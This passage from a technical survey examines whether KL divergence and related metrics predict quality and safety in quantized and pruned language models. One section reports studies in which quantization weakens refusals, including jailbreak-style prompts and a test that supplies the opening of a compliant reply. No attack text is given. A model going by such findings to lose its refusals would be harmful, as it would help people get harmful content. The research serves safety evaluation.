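Over a 300-token response, this averages 0.0009 nats per token, less than the 0.0014 that llama.cpp lists for 8-bit quantization. Yet the model now starts to comply 30% of the time instead of 2%. Summing the KL instead of averaging it avoids the dilution, but the other tokens can still contribute far more to the total than the first token does. If small differences in wording contributed 0.01 nats at each of the other tokens, they would add about 3 nats.

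Reporting KL by position would show the peak. For refusals, adding up the probability of all the usual refusal openings in each model is more informative, and here would give 0.98 and 0.70. Similarly, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that once sampling produces the first token of unlearned sensitive information, the model gives the rest high probability.

### Refusals in quantized models

Studies of how quantization affects refusals have reached very different conclusions. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found that 4-bit quantization had little effect on safety in most models and that temperature had larger effects. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, with models of up to about 7 billion parameters.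 In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points, while a standard score for text quality improved or stayed within two points of the original model's.

The largest losses may not be due to quantization alone. A 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B refused 68 points less often, but its quality score rose by 8.5 points. Rounding the weights is unlikely to improve a model that much, so a difference in how the quantized and original versions ran or received their prompts may have contributed to both changes. Kadadekar also found that the change in first-token entropy could not identify the seven cases that used GPTQ or AWQ. This is not surprising, because a model can be as certain about complying as it was about refusing.

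How researchers detect refusals also affects the result. In Abbas and colleagues' eight small models, a corrected version of their keyword detector recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4 bits. After they used human labels to adjust for errors, harmful compliance had risen by only 2.6 points. A small model that stops refusing may write something useless instead of something harmful. They based the adjustment on 100 labeled responses, and the two annotators often disagreed at first.

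A model's refusal rate can stay steady while the set of requests it refuses changes substantially. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou quantized the KV cache instead of the weights. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by 3%, and its refusal rate on 520 harmful requests fell from 63.1% to 61.9%. But it stopped refusing about 50 requests, 15.2% of those it had refused before, so it must have started refusing about 44 others. The abstract reports the lost refusals but not the new ones. At 2 bits, the overall refusal rate fell in every model, including Gemma-2-9B, where it dropped from 99% to 8%.

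Accuracy is also a poor guide to refusals. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy better than the other four models, but its refusal rate on unethical medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7% at 4 bits. The original models differed from each other by much more, with refusal rates from 10% to 75%.

### The pattern of the rounding error

Some of the disagreement may arise because each quantized model has its own rounding error. Kaya (2026) tested this in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, using greedy decoding on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. On 400 prompts written to get around safety training, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% before 4-bit quantization and 34.8% after. It also refused more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing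 harm.

In a different test, which supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B instead produced harmful content more often after quantization. An automated judge found harmful content in 18.0% of the model's continuations before quantization and 24.2% after. Human labels showed a rise of 19 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 6 to 33. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

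Kaya then replaced the real rounding error with random errors of the same size. Across six such versions of each model, the results changed by an average of −1.1 points for Llama and +0.4 for Qwen2.5. Both averages were too small to distinguish from zero, though individual Llama versions moved by as much as seven points. Doubling the real error roughly doubled its effect, and reversing its sign appeared to reverse the effect. The direction of each shift therefore depended on the particular pattern of the error. Other quantizers produce different patterns, and llama.cpp's common 4-bit format did not significantly shift either model. Pruning errors also have a different structure, so these results cannot predict how pruning would affect refusals.

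Kaya also measured how well each altered model predicted the original's replies to 200 harmless prompts. With half of the real rounding error, Llama's average log-probability fell by only 0.005 nats per token, but its compliance rate on the 400 prompts fell by 5.8 points. Qwen2.5 in MXFP4, a different 4-bit format, lost 0.265 nats per token, but its rate of harmful continuations hardly changed.

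## Closeness to the original model and quality

Kaya's experiments showed a mismatch between divergence and safety behavior, and a similar mismatch can arise between divergence and accuracy. People who choose the quantized version with the lowest KL divergence usually want the best model, but the version closest to the original does not always perform best.

### From imitation to quality

The usual argument for choosing a compressed model by KL is that the developer has already trained and tested the original, so the compressed version should do the same job in less memory. If the KL is zero after every prefix, the two models have identical next-token distributions, and with the same decoder and random numbers they produce identical text. The argument concludes that a version with a KL of 0.01 is better than one with a KL of 0.02. Many quantizers apply this reasoning directly. *G²PTQ* (2026),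 for example, uses the KL from the original model as its objective when it rounds the last block of layers.

A perfect copy is exactly as good as the original model, but the closer of two imperfect copies is not necessarily better. The original gets some questions wrong, and changing one of those answers can be an improvement. Suppose it gives one option a probability of 0.45 and another 0.40, and an intervention swaps the two probabilities. The KL divergence is 0.006 whether the swap corrects the model's answer or makes it wrong.

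The original model's weights are at a minimum of the KL, but *G²PTQ* points out that they are generally not at a minimum of the loss on a given sample of text, because that sample differs from the developer's training data. A small change to the weights may therefore lower the loss, and the opposite change would raise it by about as much, although both changes give nearly the same KL.

### How flips add up to a score

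Nikolić and colleagues express the difference between distance and quality as an identity. With *G* gains and *L* losses among *N* questions, as before, let *V* = *G* + *L* be the total number of answer flips and *f* = *G*/*V* the share that are gains. Then *G* = *fV* and *L* = (1 − *f*)*V*, so

$$\text{change in score} = \frac{G - L}{N} = \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

Three made-up versions of a model, each tested on 1,000 questions, show how the two factors combine:

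| Version | Answer flips | Share that are gains | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 25% | −2 points |
| B | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| C | 100 | 60% | +2 points |

Version A is closest to the original model and has the lowest score. The number of flips limits how far the score can move, and the share of flips that are gains determines whether it rises or falls.

In real quantized models, gains often make up close to half of the flipped answers, so small differences in their share matter. Kübler and colleagues compared two 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a share of 50.2% in the one whose accuracy held and 45.6% in the one whose accuracy fell. Two 8-bit versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 each flipped 4.18% of answers, but accuracy fell by 0.61 points in one and 0.29 in the other.

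### Sixty-nine quantized versions

Nikolić and colleagues tested whether KL can rank the versions people choose between, using 28 published versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model from Mistral. The versions ranged from about 2 to 10 bits per weight. The researchers measured KL on Wikipedia text and averaged each version's scores on tests of coding, mathematics, tool use and following instructions, plus a general knowledge test for Devstral.

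They then computed rank correlations with this average score. The correlation for KL would be −1 if lower KL always went with a higher score, and the correlation for top-1 agreement would be +1 if higher agreement always did.

| | Qwen: KL | Qwen: top-1 agreement | Devstral: KL | Devstral: top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All versions | −0.72 | +0.70 | −0.86 | +0.86 |
| Versions near the original | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.24 | +0.25 |

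"Near the original" means a KL of at most 0.064 for Qwen (17 versions) and 0.027 for Devstral (16 versions). None of the four correlations in the second row is statistically significant. Among the more heavily compressed versions, the correlations for KL are strong, at −0.80 and −0.94. KL can therefore identify badly damaged models, and those models account for most of the correlation over the full set.

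Within the near-original Qwen group, the closest version had a KL of 0.008 and an average score of 72.4. The lowest score, 70.7, belonged to a version with a KL of 0.045, and the highest, 73.1, to one with a KL of 0.050. (The highest-scoring version came from ByteShape, the company where the study's authors work.)

Top-1 agreement also fails, so the problem is not limited to distributional metrics, but this is not really separate evidence. On a single model and text, top-1 flips rise steadily with KL, as the square-root relation implies, so the two metrics rank the versions in nearly the same order. The same applies to most of the 14 variants tested, which included perplexity, longer contexts and text closer to the tasks.

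Near the original model, KL correlated with the number of benchmark answers that changed, at 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlations with the share of gains were −0.14 and −0.41, and neither was significant.

Nikolić and colleagues also tested KL on individual coding problems. In five Qwen versions, average KL was 8% to 22% higher on problems the version failed than on those it solved, too small a difference to predict failures. They then compared one ByteShape version with each of five others on problems that only one of the two had solved. The version with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it 42% to 49% of the time, which is worse than chance. This fell to 41% on 71 such problems that the original model had failed.

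This result may have little to do with individual problems. The ByteShape version had the higher overall KL in every pair, so the rule probably picked its competitor most of the time. If the ByteShape version were slightly better at this coding test, that alone would put the rule's score below 50%.

### How much could be chance

Finding no correlation among similar models is weaker evidence than finding a strong one among dissimilar models. Nikolić and colleagues set the cutoff for "near the original" at a KL below which the correlation was not significant, which partly guarantees the result. They checked this by choosing the versions that kept at least 99% of the original's average score, and again found weak correlations, −0.07 and −0.23. But choosing versions by score leaves little variation in the scores, which also weakens any correlation. The confidence intervals for the main result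 run from −0.53 to +0.54 for Qwen and from −0.63 to +0.33 for Devstral, so the data are also consistent with a moderately strong relation between KL and quality.

The Devstral results include a useful test of the benchmark noise. For six formats, two publishers released versions of the same size with almost the same KL:

| Format | KL | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Q6_K | 0.0027, 0.0027 | 71.1, 69.7 |
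| Q5_K_M | 0.0070, 0.0071 | 69.0, 69.2 |
| Q5_K_S | 0.0084, 0.0086 | 69.5, 69.5 |
| Q4_K_M | 0.0222, 0.0219 | 69.6, 69.4 |
| IQ4_NL | 0.0279, 0.0278 | 69.6, 68.5 |
| IQ4_XS | 0.0286, 0.0284 | 69.7, 69.1 |

The publishers may have used different sample text for quantization, so the two versions in a pair need not be identical. Still, two of the six pairs differ by more than a point, while all 16 near-original versions lie between 69.0 and 71.1. Much of the spread among those 16 may therefore be noise, which no metric could predict.

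A model in which lower KL really is better on average could produce the same pattern. Suppose that answer flips grow with the square root of KL, as token flips do, and that the average loss of accuracy grows in proportion to KL itself. With 1,000 test questions, the numbers might be:

| KL | Answer flips | Share that are gains | Average loss | Standard error of the score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
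| 0.04 | 10% | 40% | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 0.01 | 5% | 45% | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 0.0025 | 2.5% | 47.5% | 0.125 points | 0.5 points |

The standard error here is approximately √(flip rate/*N*). As KL falls, the average loss shrinks faster than this noise. The loss is twice the standard error at a KL of 0.04, but only a quarter of the standard error at 0.0025. By the earlier sample-size formula, reliably detecting the smaller loss would take about 125,000 questions. KL would then predict benchmark scores poorly for models close to the original, even though it tracked the average loss perfectly.

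Better tests can detect some of these small differences. Kübler and colleagues compared the original and quantized models question by question, and with about 20,000 questions they could detect the 70B model's 0.29-point loss. A comparison of that size across many near-original versions would be much more informative about KL than the present one.

Benchmarks are also narrow. Nikolić and colleagues ran most of their tests with the models' long reasoning turned off. The one test with it on, a set of word problems shown as images, gave a correlation of −0.51 between KL and score among the near-original Qwen versions. This is one of the few significant results in this group, and with many tests it could be due to chance. It would also make sense if small errors do more harm in longer answers.

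### Equal divergence, unequal damage

Noise cannot explain a comparison that Felicio made between two pruning methods. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights, while Wanda also takes into account how large the inputs to each weight typically are. Felicio compared versions of Gemma-3-4B pruned by each method, both with a KL of 0.10 on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K and with nearly equal token flip rates:

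| Method | KL | Change in GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 0.10 | −33.3 points |
| Wanda | 0.10 | +4.8 points |

Wanda's gain may be partly due to chance, but a gap of 38 points is far too large for chance to explain. Matching the flip rates also rules out the earlier objection that an average KL can hide very different numbers of changed tokens.

The difference must come from which tokens changed and what happened afterwards. Replacing "then" with "so" may leave a solution intact, while changing a digit can ruin it. Both metrics were also measured with teacher forcing, which does not show whether a pruned model recovers from its own mistakes. Felicio's comparison does not separate these explanations. It covers one model, with a larger KL than a typical 4-bit version, so gaps this wide may be rare among models closer to the original. Still, it shows that KL and the token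 flip rate, even together, do not determine accuracy.

### Two standards of losslessness

Helcig and colleagues make the strongest case that a small enough divergence is safe. They measure fidelity by the expected acceptance rate, which averages the acceptance probability from speculative decoding (one minus total variation) over the positions in a text. Suppose an intervention changes the next-token probabilities at one position from (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.45, 0.30, 0.17, 0.08). The smaller of the two probabilities for each token is 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to an acceptance probability of 0.95. They count only the original model's ten most likely tokens, which usually hold nearly all the probability.

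They call a quantized model distribution-lossless if its acceptance rate is at least 0.99, and task-lossless if its benchmark accuracy stays within the variation that sampling causes in the original. In practice, they aimed for 99% of the original's average accuracy. Their method gives sensitive layers more bits and searches for the smallest model that meets either standard. The results below average seven benchmark scores over three sampling runs:

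| Model | Distribution-lossless: bits per weight | Accuracy kept | Task-lossless: bits per weight | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.70 | 99.3% | 4.72 | 100.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.98 | 100.3% | 3.59 | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5.19 | 99.7% | 3.30 | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.55 | 99.9% | 3.59 | 99.1% |

For some models, the acceptance target was lowered slightly, to 0.985. The more faithful version scored higher in three of the four models, but the differences were a point or less. For someone who cares only about these benchmarks, the added fidelity takes one to three extra bits per weight and brings little visible benefit.

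Helcig and colleagues also added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of six models and tested them on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, coding and retrieval. Accuracy held steady until KL reached about 0.01, then fell. Mathematics and coding were among the more sensitive tasks.

This does not have to mean that accuracy is completely unaffected below 0.01. For small divergences, the same researchers use a straight line,

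$$\text{share of accuracy kept} \approx 1 - \alpha\,\text{KL}$$

and estimate the slope α from a single quantized version. One 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B had a KL of 0.0172 and kept 97.9% of the original's accuracy, which gives a slope of 1.2. On that line, a KL of 0.01 would cost 1.2% of the original's accuracy and a KL of 0.001 would cost 0.12%, too little to notice in most tests. Keeping 99% would require a KL of about 0.008.

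The line is only approximate. It predicts a loss of 6.1% for a 3-bit version of the same model with a KL of 0.051, but the actual loss was 4.0%. For Llama-3.3-70B, one 4-bit version with a KL of 0.0244 kept 99.9% of the accuracy, while another with a KL of 0.0150 kept 99.5%. KL would predict the opposite order, though a difference this small could be due to chance. Both versions lost far less accuracy than the 8B model's slope would predict, so a KL limit that suits one model may be needlessly strict for another.

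Random noise is also a favorable test for average KL, because it is not especially likely to concentrate on the tokens that decide an answer, whereas fine-tuning or a steering vector might. When changes are concentrated on those tokens, averaging can hide the damage, as it did for refusals. If an intervention swaps probabilities of 0.95 for the right final answer and 0.05 for a wrong one, and changes nothing else in a 300-token reply, the average KL is 0.009, just under the limit at which accuracy seemed unaffected. An average KL below 0.01 is good evidence that ordinary quantization, with its small, scattered errors, has preserved accuracy, but it is much weaker evidence for interventions that target specific outputs.

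### Choosing a quantizer by KL

KL has worked well as a guide to building quantized models. In *QDA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent combine and adjust quantization methods for reasoning models. Fully testing one candidate took 23 to 86 hours of GPU time, because it required generating about ten thousand long answers. The agent instead compared candidates by their KL on reasoning text written by the original model, which used less than a three-hundredth of the compute.

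Across 44 pairs of quantized versions, the version with lower KL was more accurate in 82% (about 36 pairs). The version with lower layer-by-layer error, which GPTQ minimizes, was more accurate in 73% (about 32 pairs). Guessing would be right half the time. Some accuracy gaps were large. GPTQ and AWQ, another common method, differed by 5.1 points on one model at 4 bits and by 12.3 points at 3 bits. The success rate over all pairs therefore doesn't show how well KL ranks versions whose accuracies are within a point of each other.

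The final models are more persuasive evidence because Li and colleagues kept the benchmarks hidden from the agent during the search and tested only the version it submitted. Averaged over four reasoning models, these versions beat the best published recipe by 0.9 points with 4-bit weights, 1.4 points when the activations were also reduced to 8 bits, and 2.2 points with 3-bit weights. Reducing KL thus helped find better models, and the gain was largest at 3 bits, where quantization usually does the most damage.

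Part of the credit belongs to another check, in which the agent had promising candidates write complete long answers to catch loops that KL measured on the original model's text can miss. The system also treated very small differences in KL as ties. Rebuilding the same recipe with a different random sample of text changed the KL by 0.5% to 1.6%, so a smaller gap between two candidates could be due to the sample.

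These results are compatible with those of Nikolić and colleagues. A search that starts from imperfect recipes begins with large errors, and lowering KL removes many of them. Once several versions are close to the original model, the remaining differences in KL may be too small to predict which version will score higher.

### When fidelity is the goal

For some purposes, a modified model only needs to match the original, and even a better answer is a failure if it differs. In speculative decoding, the target model rejects a draft token that differs from its own choice, even if the draft's token would have led to a better text. Felicio gives two other examples. A service may store the original's answers and reuse them alongside new ones from the compressed model, so the two need to agree. Software developers run regression tests, which compare a new version's output with a saved copy to catch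 unintended changes. In all these cases, counting changed tokens or answers on the actual task directly measures whether the requirement is met, without assuming anything about quality.

Fidelity can also protect properties that a benchmark score leaves out. Helcig and colleagues counted the reasoning tokens that versions of Qwen3-8B used on GSM8K:

| Version | Accuracy | Average reasoning tokens |
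|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.1% | 2,051 |
| Distribution-lossless | 93.8% | 2,051 |
| Task-lossless | 94.7% | 2,097 |
| Uniform 4-bit | 94.6% | 2,111 |

The distribution-lossless version avoided the extra reasoning noted earlier for the uniform 4-bit version, but the task-lossless version wrote about 2% more than the original. The increases for the uniform 4-bit and task-lossless versions were small but statistically clear, and they remained when the researchers looked only at problems that both the quantized model and the original solved in all three runs. Measuring accuracy alone would miss the extra computation that this longer output requires.

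Safety testing can also require fidelity. If an organization has tested the original model and wants the results to hold for a compressed version, the two must behave alike on the prompts it tested. A higher benchmark score does not guarantee this, and neither does a low KL divergence on ordinary text, as Kaya's results for Llama showed.
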